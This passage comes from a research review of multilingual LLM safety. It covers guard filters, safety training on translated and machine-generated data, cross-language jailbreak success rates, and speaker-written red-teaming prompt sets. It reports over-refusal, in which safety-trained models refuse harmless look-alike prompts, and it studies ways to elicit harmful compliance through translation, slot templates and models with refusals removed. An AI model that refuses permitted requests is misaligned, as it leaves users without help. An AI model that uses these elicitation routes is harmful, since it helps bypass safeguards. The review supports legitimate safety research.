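| LionGuard 2 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Filters handle the first set well, perhaps because many unsafe prompts contain obvious warning words. They do much worse on local norms, even in English, so language isn't the only problem. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, though. Counting sensitive requests as safe leaves fewer harmful ones, which lowers the AUPRC of any filter, even one that guesses at random. Comparisons between filters on the same set are more reliable, and they show that LionGuard 2's strength in Singlish doesn't extend to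 the whole region.

SEA-Guard was trained on about 870,000 machine-generated examples per language, which were built around local topics and invented local speakers rather than translated. On a benchmark of local norms in Southeast Asian languages, it beat Qwen3Guard by 14 points but beat the larger ShieldGemma by only 2. Largely the same team built the filter and the benchmark. Native speakers rated about 8% of a sample of the training data as poor in both writing and labels. Most of those examples were in Burmese, where the generating model sometimes switched to Thai or English.

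The experience with "sensitive" items suggests that no fixed set of labels will suit everyone. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten African languages, uses written policies instead. Experts supplied questions on social, political and personal matters, which were turned into conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation comes with a policy and a label for whether the assistant broke it. Because the filter applies a stated rule, a community can change the rule without retraining the filter. This makes disagreements about harm explicit, but the filter still has to interpret both the rule and the conversation correctly.

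A written policy doesn't guarantee equal treatment between languages. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes tests of filters at Mozilla.ai based on 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers had found recurring failures in models' answers, such as unsafe referrals, and the team used these to write policies in English and Farsi. The filters often gave different scores under the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. They also approved claims they had no way to check, such as whether an aid organisation existed.

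The team then gave the filters tools such as web search. In a session with 35 participants, the verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time. Search sometimes confirmed an answer and sometimes exposed an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about four tool calls per run, while GPT-5 Nano rarely made any. Search can help with facts, but it can't make a filter apply a policy equally in English and Farsi.

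### Where machine translation is poor

Translating text before screening it is risky where translation is poor, because its advantage is smallest there. PolyGuard and SEALGuard also depend on translation, but through their training data. CultureGuard's label check can remove bad examples but can't replace them, and it is likely to leave mostly simple sentences that survive translation in both directions.

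A classifier trained on local text, such as LionGuard 2, remains usable because it needs no translation. Training it takes only about 20,000 comments and a few minutes of computing. But Tan and colleagues used language models to label the comments, and in a language those models handle poorly, speakers would have to label them instead.

The embedding model must also represent the language well. LionGuard 2's Tamil F1 was 67% with OpenAI's embeddings and 4% with one of Cohere's. Before collecting much data, a team can check this by labelling a few hundred texts and comparing several embedding models on them.

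Without local data, the remaining option is a filter trained in other languages. When Joshi and colleagues raised the number of training languages from two to four, average F1 on requests in 17 languages rose from 79% to 84%. With twelve training languages, it reached only 85%. The test languages that were new to the filter included Danish, Finnish and Hebrew, so this is weak evidence about Twi or Lao. If neither translators nor embedding models handle a language, there is no good evidence for any of these designs. A service that gives medical or legal advice in that language would need speakers to review its answers.

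## Safety training on translated and machine-generated data

Developers rarely have safety examples written by speakers of a low-resource language, so they mostly train on English examples, machine translations of those examples, and prompts or answers generated by other models. Training on this data can remove most of the measured safety gap in some models. But it can also make a model worse at maths or more likely to refuse harmless requests, and in one experiment it made a model much less safe.

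### Training in English alone

In Shin and Hwang's tests, 2,000 English safety examples made Llama-3.1-8B safer in every language but did not make Qwen3-8B any safer in Swahili. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison in 12 European languages. It started from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had already removed the refusal direction. These models complied with 59% and 68% of harmful prompts before training, so most refusals afterwards had to come from the new data.

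The dataset, RefusEU, is machine-made. Language models wrote harmful prompts directly in each language, and two filters had to agree that a prompt was harmful. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a refusal to each prompt, and a copy without its refusal direction wrote a harmful answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues used these pairs for DPO. They tried four mixtures of languages, and the models then complied with this share of harmful test prompts:

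| Training data | Pairs | 8B, Western languages | 8B, other languages | 70B, Western languages | 70B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six Western languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

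The Western languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues call the second group low-resource, although Polish is well resourced by most definitions.

English-only training was not enough for the larger model, which still complied with 19.8% of harmful prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages reduced its overall average compliance rate to 0.5%. The full mixture also has 12 times as many pairs, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data rather than the choice of languages.

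The opposite was true of the smaller 8B model, which complied with 2.5% of prompts on average after English-only training and 3.5% after training on all 12 languages. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the balanced mixture as best for both models.

Another set of runs trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. The model complied with 2.5% of prompts across the 12 languages after English training, and with 20.8% after Latvian training. Even on Latvian prompts, it complied less often after English training than after Latvian training (6.2% against 8.1%). English training also worked better than same-language training for Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian. Machine-generated data in the user's own language is therefore not automatically better than English data, at least for a small model that writes English much better.

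English-only training also made the small model answer in the user's language far less often. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also refuses almost every harmful request with the same English sentence. An English refusal still withholds the harmful information, but it's little use to a Slovak speaker who mentions suicide and needs to know where to get help.

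General knowledge barely changed. On Global MMLU, a multilingual exam-style test, no mixture lowered either model's average by more than about 0.3 points. But the 8B model's writing became somewhat less fluent and correct, mostly in the second group of languages.

These low compliance rates probably overstate how well the method works. The test prompts came from the same generators and crime categories as the training prompts. The models had also been through Meta's safety training, and removing one direction may have left much of it in place. If so, DPO only had to restore behaviour the models had already learned. Every training pair rewards a refusal, and the main tests include no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it is unclear how much over-refusal the training caused.

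### How MSafeTemp turns English prompts into 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in October 2026, uses the most elaborate translation method so far. One obstacle to translating harmful prompts is that well-aligned models often refuse to translate them. The ETH team gets round this by taking out the dangerous words first. Its corpus, MSafeTemp, comes from five steps:

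1. Google's Gemma-4-31B replaces the few words that make an English prompt harmful with a labelled slot. "How do I make methamphetamine at home?", to take an invented example, becomes "How do I make (illicit substance) at home?" A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense.
2. Gemma translates the words around the slot. The judge checks the meaning, the slot and the language, and Gemma then corrects only the parts that the judge flagged, up to three times. Gemma also produces two paraphrases, so each English prompt yields three templates per language.
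3. Gemma fills the slots with harmful terms in the target language, five times per template. The judge discards prompts that are no longer harmful or coherent.
4. Gemma fills the same slots with harmless terms such as "soap". This gives a harmless twin with nearly the same wording.
5. For every language except English and Zulu, Gemma writes a "cultural card" that lists local groups, organisations, events and institutions. Where a local name fits a slot, Gemma inserts it and adjusts the grammar around it.

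CultureGuard, the filter project, adapts prompts to a culture before translating them. The ETH team translates first and then adds local names, so it can compare a translated prompt with its localised version with little else changed.

The pipeline turned 2,500 English prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The team reserved 500 of the English prompts, and everything derived from them, for testing. It also turned 200 prompts from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages. The fillings vary widely, and no single term makes up more than 1% of a language's harmful fillings. But all this material comes from 2,700 English requests. Having Gemma fill more slots can't add a type of harm that none of those requests covers, such as a scam that only works with a local payment system.

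An early model judge sometimes concluded in its reasoning that a prompt was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict. These contradictions accounted for most early rejections. The team now has the judge answer yes or no on each criterion separately and combines the answers in code. The team also dropped an automatic grammar check after an audit in German found that most of the errors it flagged were not real errors.

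Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers gave 600 judgments on prompts in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. Some of the responses counted as over-refusals on this test are therefore reasonable.

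### Recent open models on the translated prompts

The next table covers the 200 HarmBench requests. The first three columns give the share of harmful prompts each model complied with, and the last gives the share of harmless twins it refused.

| Model | Original English | Translated | With local names | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
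| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo-3.1-32B refused all 200 original prompts but complied with about one in seven translated ones, which is the clearest example of why testing only in English is not enough. Qwen3.5-27B complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in all three versions and still answered nearly all the harmless prompts paired with them, so an open model of moderate size can be safe in many languages without refusing everything. GPT-OSS-20B was equally hard to misuse but refused almost a third of the paired harmless prompts. It belongs to the same family as the judge model, which may affect its scores.

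Llama-3.3-70B complied most often in English, and it did so on the held-out WildGuardMix prompts too. However, the English prompts are the untouched originals, while the prompts in other languages are refilled templates. Part of the difference could come from the new fillings and wording rather than the language.

Local names did not make attacks more effective overall. They lowered compliance in five of seven leading models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix, and raised it mainly in Apertus-8B and an Olmo model. With the wording held fixed, attacks using local and generic terms succeeded at about the same rate, but often on different requests. Of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term, only 40% to 45% succeeded with both.

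The ETH team concludes that localised prompts expose failures that translation misses. That is probably right, but some of the disagreement between localised and translated prompts would occur between any two sets of fillings. Testing one filling per template missed about half of the templates that at least one filling could break. In either case, the practical advice is to test each request with several fillings, including local ones.

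### Training on MSafeTemp

The team then trained four open models on the corpus. It first used SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, then DPO on pairs of the model's own answers. The results below use HarmBench prompts in many languages, together with GSM8K, a test of school maths problems:

| Model | Stage | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless twins | GSM8K |
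|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| | SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | Original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| | SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction in compliance, but it also made every model in the table refuse more harmless twins. DPO reversed that increase in refusals for Apertus and almost completely reversed it for Llama. After DPO, Olmo still refused about seven times as many twins as it had before SFT.

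Llama's maths score on GSM8K fell sharply, from 84.0% to 68.5%, and its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 72.0% to 63.6%. The ETH team suspects that its general instruction data was partly to blame. This is plausible, since poor instruction data can weaken a model even without any safety examples. Training a model on the general instructions alone would show how much of the loss comes from the safety data. Until that is done, it's unclear whether multilingual safety training usually lowers maths scores this much. Recalibration with a few examples avoids most of the loss because it doesn't change the model's weights.

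The gains are also much larger on prompts from the team's own pipeline than on other tests. On the Aya red-teaming prompts, Llama's unsafe rate fell only from 0.8% to 0.5%, though it had little room to fall. On a multilingual toxicity test, it rose from 4.4% to 6.1%. On OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The team's judge classified about 20% of those prompts as harmful, so some of the extra refusals may be correct.

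Safety also improved in languages absent from the training data, by nearly as much as in those included, which is the most relevant result for low-resource languages. At least 16 of the 60 test languages are missing from the 44-language corpus. Developers may therefore not need safety data in every language. But the test prompts in the new languages came from the same pipeline as the training data, so they were the kind of request the models had been trained on. The protection is less certain to extend to requests that speakers write themselves.

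### Using English preferences as the target

Adding more translated pairs is not the only way to strengthen a weak language. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own behaviour in English as the target. They start from how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one, which they call the reward gap:

gap = (log-probability of the safe answer ÷ its length) − (log-probability of the unsafe answer ÷ its length)

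In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili. The gap is logarithmic, so 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe English answer is nearly five times as probable as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili, it is only about 5% more probable. On the same 100 prompts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English, 15% in Arabic and 57% in Swahili.

MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each other language up to the English one:

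loss = average of (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)² + average of ‖new English activations − original English activations‖²

β scales the first gap. The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed during training, and the second term keeps the model's processing of English close to what it was. DPO keeps rewarding a model for widening the gap between two answers, even when a bad translation has made them hard to tell apart. MPO instead sets a target gap for each pair, and overshooting it raises the loss.

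The training set was tiny, at 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. On the MultiJail prompts, attack success for Llama-3.1-8B fell as follows:

| Training | Average of six languages | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

With the same translated pairs, DPO barely improved safety in Swahili. MPO preserved most general abilities, with a slight loss on a multilingual knowledge test and a gain on multilingual maths. When Zhao and colleagues used the gap in Bengali as MPO's target instead, average attack success rose to 58.2%, well above the untrained model's.

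Zhao and colleagues also tested translations from three models of increasing size. MPO did best with all three, while the standard methods' results varied noticeably with the translator. Adding more pairs brought diminishing returns for every method and eventually made some of the standard ones worse. They conclude that a better training signal helps far more than more data. The evidence supports this for translations of a single English dataset, but new text from speakers could still be useful because it could cover requests that the English dataset lacks.

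### A model that teaches itself from English

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer in each language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, need only the translated requests. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Here both are the same model with different prompts. The student sees a harmful request in Javanese, for example. The teacher sees the Javanese request, the English original and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Javanese. The teacher therefore tends to refuse, and training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

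loss = average over tokens of w × KL(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. The weight w is the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 for a word like "cannot" and the student gives that word a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.81. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is about 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where the student is likely to diverge from a confident refusal by the teacher.

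Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested ten languages, with these results for Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Bengali (in training) | Swahili (not in training) | Javanese (not in training) | Multilingual knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 69.5% | 39.4% | 48.2% |
| SFT | 1.6% | 50.8% | 6.3% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 1.6% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 41.5% |
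| MPO | 22.2% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 48.2% |

The language columns give attack success on MultiJail, and the last column gives accuracy. Self-distillation is the only method that did well in every language shown without lowering the knowledge score. MPO looks weaker here than in its own paper. Across all ten languages, DPO had a lower attack success rate than MPO on this model (8.4% against 11.8%), but MPO did better on Qwen3-8B. The ranking evidently depends on the model and the training prompts, so it makes sense for a developer to try more than one method.

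Qin and colleagues count invalid answers, such as nonsense, as successful attacks, which inflates the starting rates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested the same Llama model on the same prompts but counted unsafe and invalid answers separately. Its unsafe rate averaged about 20% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, roughly half the 41% that Qin and colleagues report. The teams may have used different settings, but invalid answers probably explain much of the difference. Self-distillation still shows an improvement over the lower starting rate, since unsafe and invalid answers together average under 4% in these languages afterwards.

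For Qwen3-8B in Swahili, separating unsafe answers from invalid ones changes the conclusion. One version of self-distillation cut attack success from 94.9% to 63.8%, but only 6.7 points of that 63.8% were unsafe answers, and the other 57.1 were invalid. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 87% of the original model's Swahili answers were invalid. A model that can hardly write Swahili needs general Swahili text before safety training can do much for it.

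Self-distillation needs a model that already refuses reliably in English, as well as good translations of the requests. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating answers at zero for their method and $1,200 for the preference methods, but these figures exclude all other costs. Giving the teacher a correct refusal instead of the English request cut Llama's knowledge score from 48.2% to 18.6%. Neither this study nor *MPO* includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in its main tests, so both methods could be causing over-refusal that their knowledge and maths scores don't measure.

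*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, enforcing consistency between languages during safety training. According to Qin and colleagues, this reduces the need for answers in low-resource languages but still depends heavily on English answers.

### When copied refusals make a model less safe

Copying answers from a different, safer model seems like an obvious shortcut. Zhang and colleagues sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts. They then trained three smaller models on its answers without filtering them. All three gave more unsafe answers afterwards:

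| Model | Before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Gemma's rise of 16.6 points was not due to chance, since repeated runs averaged 19.7%. Llama's small rise was not statistically significant. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

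The likely cause is the roughly one third of o1-mini's answers that Zhang and colleagues call "boundary" cases. In these, o1-mini discussed sensitive history, worked through a multiple-choice question about safe behaviour or steered a role-play away from harm, rather than refusing outright. A small model that imitates such answers may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning where to stop. When the team kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's rise shrank to 7 points. The filtered set was also much smaller, so part of the improvement could come from less training.

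Training on partial answers isn't always harmful. MSafeTemp also includes requests that call for a careful, incomplete answer, and models trained on it became safer. But a second model checked the answers, and such requests made up only about a tenth of the harmless prompts. A team that copies answers from a stronger model should at least sort them before training and run a safety test in each language afterwards.

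Filtering did not repair the damage to reasoning. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers, and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals only. Qwen's score fell by about 4 to 5 points in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also found that safety training can make a model both more fluent and more dangerous. After training, Qwen3-8B gave about 10% fewer invalid answers in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, but its unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

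### Whether speakers of other languages lose more helpfulness

Safety training can make answers to harmless questions vaguer even when the model doesn't refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures this by comparing four large open models with copies that lack the refusal direction, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. GPT-5-mini picks the more helpful answer in each pair, and the "safety cost" in a language is how often it picks the copy's answer.

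Averaged over Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, the reduction was 32% in English, 36% in Chinese, 41% in Thai and 44% in Korean. Refusals explain only part of the difference. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models refused barely more often than the copies, but some of their answers contained less practical detail, which a test that only counts refusals would miss.

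"Cost" is a slightly misleading name because all four figures are below 50%, which means the judge preferred the safety-trained model overall in every language. Removing the refusal direction may have damaged the copies. The researchers found that any damage to their performance on ordinary tasks was similar across languages, so the comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

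Qwen3-32B had a cost of 57% in English and 44% to 56% in the other languages for which the paper tabulates it, which contradicts the abstract's claim that speakers of other languages consistently bear a higher cost than English speakers. The researchers got a similar result when they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with 20,000 English safety examples and one with ordinary instructions instead. The cost was 58% in English and averaged 42% in four other languages. They attribute the lower cost to safeguards that fail to engage outside English, so it is of little benefit to those users.

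Safety training can therefore reduce helpfulness more in some languages than in others, and which language loses most depends on the model. The study covers only English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The effect on helpfulness in languages such as Hausa or Khmer is unknown, including whether it rises or falls.

### Languages that machines translate badly

All these methods except English-only training depend on models that can handle the target language, and no one has tested them on languages the models can't handle. Zhao and colleagues came closest by using three translation models, but even the smallest could translate all six languages in their study. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that poor translations can harm self-distillation but don't measure how much.

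MSafeTemp's judges approved 99.5% of its training templates across 44 languages. The translations could be that good, but a judge that reads a language poorly would also approve most of what it saw. The human check is too small to rule this out, since it covers only 11 languages with one or two raters in each. The model that scores the trained models' answers comes from the same family as the one that approved the training data, so the two may miss the same errors. Judges from another family gave results in the same direction on a sample of 5,000 answers, which supports the overall trend but is weak evidence about any one language.

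If Gemma mistranslates a template and nobody notices, the error can also spread to up to five harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. A model trained on them may then learn to refuse or answer the wrong requests. Asking speakers to check the templates before they are filled in would take far less work than checking 1.8 million finished prompts.

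## Safety data written by speakers of the language

Translated safety data takes its requests from English, so it tends to miss harms that the English requests leave out. Speakers of a language can write requests about those harms, in words people actually use. Data written by speakers may well close the safety gap better than translated data does, but there is very little direct evidence of this, because researchers have mostly used speaker-written data to measure models and have rarely trained on it.

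### Who writes the prompts

The best-known collection is the Aya red-teaming set from the AI company Cohere. Red-teaming means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers to write 7,419 harmful prompts in eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino. The writers worked from a list of harm categories, translated their own prompts into English and marked each harm as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help with suicide, while recognising a local one takes cultural or historical knowledge. In one local prompt, a Filipino speaker asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't get an education. About a third of the prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

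For *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a small team of native speakers wrote 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, in the style of children and teenagers. The team first listed subtopics within each of 11 categories to avoid repeating requests. Chatbots suggested some subtopics and phrasings, but the writers edited or rewrote every suggestion. Some prompts mix in Russian, as young people in Kazakhstan do.

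A cheaper option is to adapt an existing set. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,042 Chinese questions. Eight graduate students translated them into Kazakh and Russian by way of English, and replaced the Chinese references. For example, a request for Tencent's confidential files became one for Kazakhtelecom's. Six speakers then added 1,659 questions specific to Kazakhstan or Russia, on subjects such as politics, disputed history and ethnic relations. These include indirect versions of the harmful questions and harmless questions that look harmful.

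*AfriGuard* used speakers to check safety data rather than write it. xAI's Grok 3 model wrote scenarios and prompts in English for ten African languages, and Google's service translated them. Three paid speakers per language judged whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic, labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe, and reviewed the translations. The team chose this method partly to spare speakers repeated exposure to harmful text. Speakers could reject a bad scenario, but they didn't choose which harms to include. Those came from the model and from a list of categories that the team drew up with advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa.

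All of these projects used a list of harms. A list improves coverage, but writers who start from one may not think of harms outside it. The Kazakh team extended the usual categories with family conflict and pressure at school, which its members considered common in young people's questions.

### Disagreement and cost

Speakers of the same language often disagree about the type of harm. *AfriGuard* settled it by majority vote among the three annotators and a language coordinator. The Kazakh team instead wrote rules for common overlaps between types, so a prompt about self-harm after a family argument always counts as self-harm.

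Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026), in *Pak3H*, used voting to decide how to adapt three English benchmarks to Urdu. Student annotators first judged whether each item could be translated directly, needed Pakistani details or made no sense in Pakistan. Items without a majority went to new annotators, and the team dropped those that still had none. Agreement was 91% on everyday instructions but only 69% on the truthfulness questions. In the pilot, annotators disagreed over a question about what currency a traveller to France and Denmark would need.

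Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, objects to treating disagreement between annotators as noise, because it can reflect real differences between speakers. This matters especially for safety data, where people from two regions may disagree about whether a joke is an insult. A majority vote hides that disagreement, and dropping the item leaves a test with easier cases. Publishing each annotator's vote would take almost no extra work and would let others decide how to handle disagreements.

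*AfriGuard* paid its 30 annotators more than the average daily wage in their countries. Three labels on each of about 2,000 prompts make about 6,000 judgments per language, not counting the work of assigning categories and checking translations. Writing a prompt takes longer than labelling one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a speaker writes 15 prompts an hour, annotators label 60 an hour, and everyone earns $15 an hour. Then 900 prompts with three labels each would take 60 hours to write and 45 to label, and wages would total about $1,600. This leaves out recruitment, training, management and support for people who read harmful text all day. Still, it suggests that wages alone don't explain why such data is scarce.

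### What speaker-made tests have found

*Qorǵau* gives the best evidence that speakers find problems that adapted questions miss. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human ones about 90% of the time in both languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from three commercial models. The columns for general risks give the lowest and highest rates across five areas.

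| Model | Kazakh, general risks | Kazakh, regional questions | Russian, general risks | Russian, regional questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.1% to 4.9% | 9.0% | 0% to 1.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% to 7.7% | 10.7% | 0% to 6.9% | 28.0% |
| YandexGPT | 4.5% to 17.9% | 10.2% | 0.6% to 17.0% | 4.9% |

Claude and GPT-4o did worst on the regional questions in both languages. YandexGPT, from a Russian company, handled them much better in Russian, so a developer that knows a region can apparently prepare a model for them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having speakers write the questions, because the regional questions also cover different subjects, and political history may be hard for models whoever writes the prompt.

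Eight of the eleven models tested in both languages looked safer in Kazakh than in Russian, partly because regional questions make up 38% of the Russian set and only 28% of the Kazakh one. But on 500 matched questions, GPT-4o still gave fewer unsafe answers in Kazakh (8) than in Russian (27). Goloburda and colleagues suspect that models often missed the risk in a Kazakh question and replied with harmless generalities. Llama-3.1-70B gave more unsafe answers in Kazakh (50) than in Russian (34), and the most (86) when the questions mixed the two languages.

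In *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001 prompts, which Zaghouani and colleagues present as a sign of safety gaps in Kazakh. This figure is easy to misread because many of the published examples are harmless questions that a model should answer, such as whether it is normal to feel dizzy on standing up, or whom to talk to about wanting to hurt oneself. The prompts are still useful, but someone needs to specify what a good answer to each would look like before scores on them are very informative.

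Hashmat and colleagues compared human editing with raw machine translation. Both Urdu versions started from the same English benchmarks:

| Test | English | Urdu, edited by speakers | Urdu, raw translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: answers flagged as unsafe (lower is better) | 74.12% | 88.74% | 93.06% |
| Honesty: composite score of GPT-4o-mini | 70.21% | 50.62% | 47.81% |
| Helpfulness: win rate of DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.64% | 29.26% | 26.16% |

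Raw translation made the results look worse on all three tests. If the edited version is more accurate, translation problems account for about 13% of the apparent gap between English and Urdu in honesty, 23% in harmlessness and 37% in helpfulness. That is a good reason to have speakers edit a test before using it, although most of the gap remains after editing.

The harmlessness figures come from a classifier trained mainly on English. The answers it graded seem to be those from the English dataset, translated into Urdu. If so, the scores are little evidence of how any chatbot behaves in Urdu. Hashmat and colleagues argue that the classifier is reliable because it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample in Urdu, compared with 92% in English. But if all the disagreements in Urdu were false alarms, the true rate would be about 77%, close to the English figure. The drop from 93.06% to 88.74%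 may therefore mean only that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on edited Urdu.

*Pak3H* also consists mostly of edited translations. The annotators judged that 85% of its items needed no cultural changes, so it provides more evidence about the value of correcting translations than about prompts that speakers write from scratch.

### Cohere's training experiments

Aakanksha and colleagues went further than most by training a model. They took six of the eight languages, all medium- or high-resource by the thresholds Deng and colleagues used, and sampled 50 global and 50 local prompts in each. Cohere's Command R+ rephrased these to produce more prompts. Two models then answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer, which produced 5,457 preference pairs. The team mixed these with 30,000 general examples and used them to train an early 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, first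 with SFT and then DPO.

To see whether local and global harms need separate treatment, they also trained versions on only one kind. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with the first row calculated from the published reductions:

| Safety examples in training | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
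| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Local and global examples each helped with both local and global harms, and local examples did best even on global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues found this surprising. It may be because local prompts are more varied or subtle, so the model learns a broader idea of harm from them. I wouldn't rely much on the ranking, because with SFT alone, local examples beat global ones by only 0.5 points on local harms and 1.7 on global ones.

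The choice of judge is a larger concern. In a sample of the original model's answers, native speakers rated 57% harmful, while GPT-4 rated 31% harmful. After SFT and DPO, native speakers rated 31% harmful and GPT-4 rated 14%. The training clearly reduced harm by either measure, but about twice as much remained as GPT-4 detected. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates as harmless. A foreign judge is most likely to miss local harms. In French, the rate of harmful answers to local prompts rose after training, even though the overall rate fell.

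The experiment compares local topics with global ones. Speakers wrote the original prompts for both, so the experiment can't show whether their prompts work better than translations.

The Aya prompts are much easier for newer models to handle safely, as the results for the original Llama-3.1-8B in *How I Aligned Your Model* showed. Developers have adopted the machine-expansion part of Cohere's recipe more than the speaker-written part. For instance, no human annotators checked *AfriGuard*'s extended training set, which has scenarios for 40 countries.

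### Few projects train on speakers' data

The table covers seven collections that speakers wrote, edited or checked, including the Albanian set and LoDNA, the localised African prompts from earlier sections:

| Collection | What speakers did | Use by its creators |
|---|---|---|
| Aya red-teaming | Wrote the prompts | Testing, and training on machine-made variants |
| *KZ-SafetyPrompts* | Wrote the prompts | Testing |
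| AlbanianLLMSafety | Wrote the prompts | None yet |
| *Qorǵau* | Translated, localised and wrote prompts | Testing |
| LoDNA | Corrected translations and localised prompts | Studying activations and answers |
| *Pak3H* | Edited and localised translations | Testing |
| *AfriGuard* | Checked generated prompts and translations | Testing and training |

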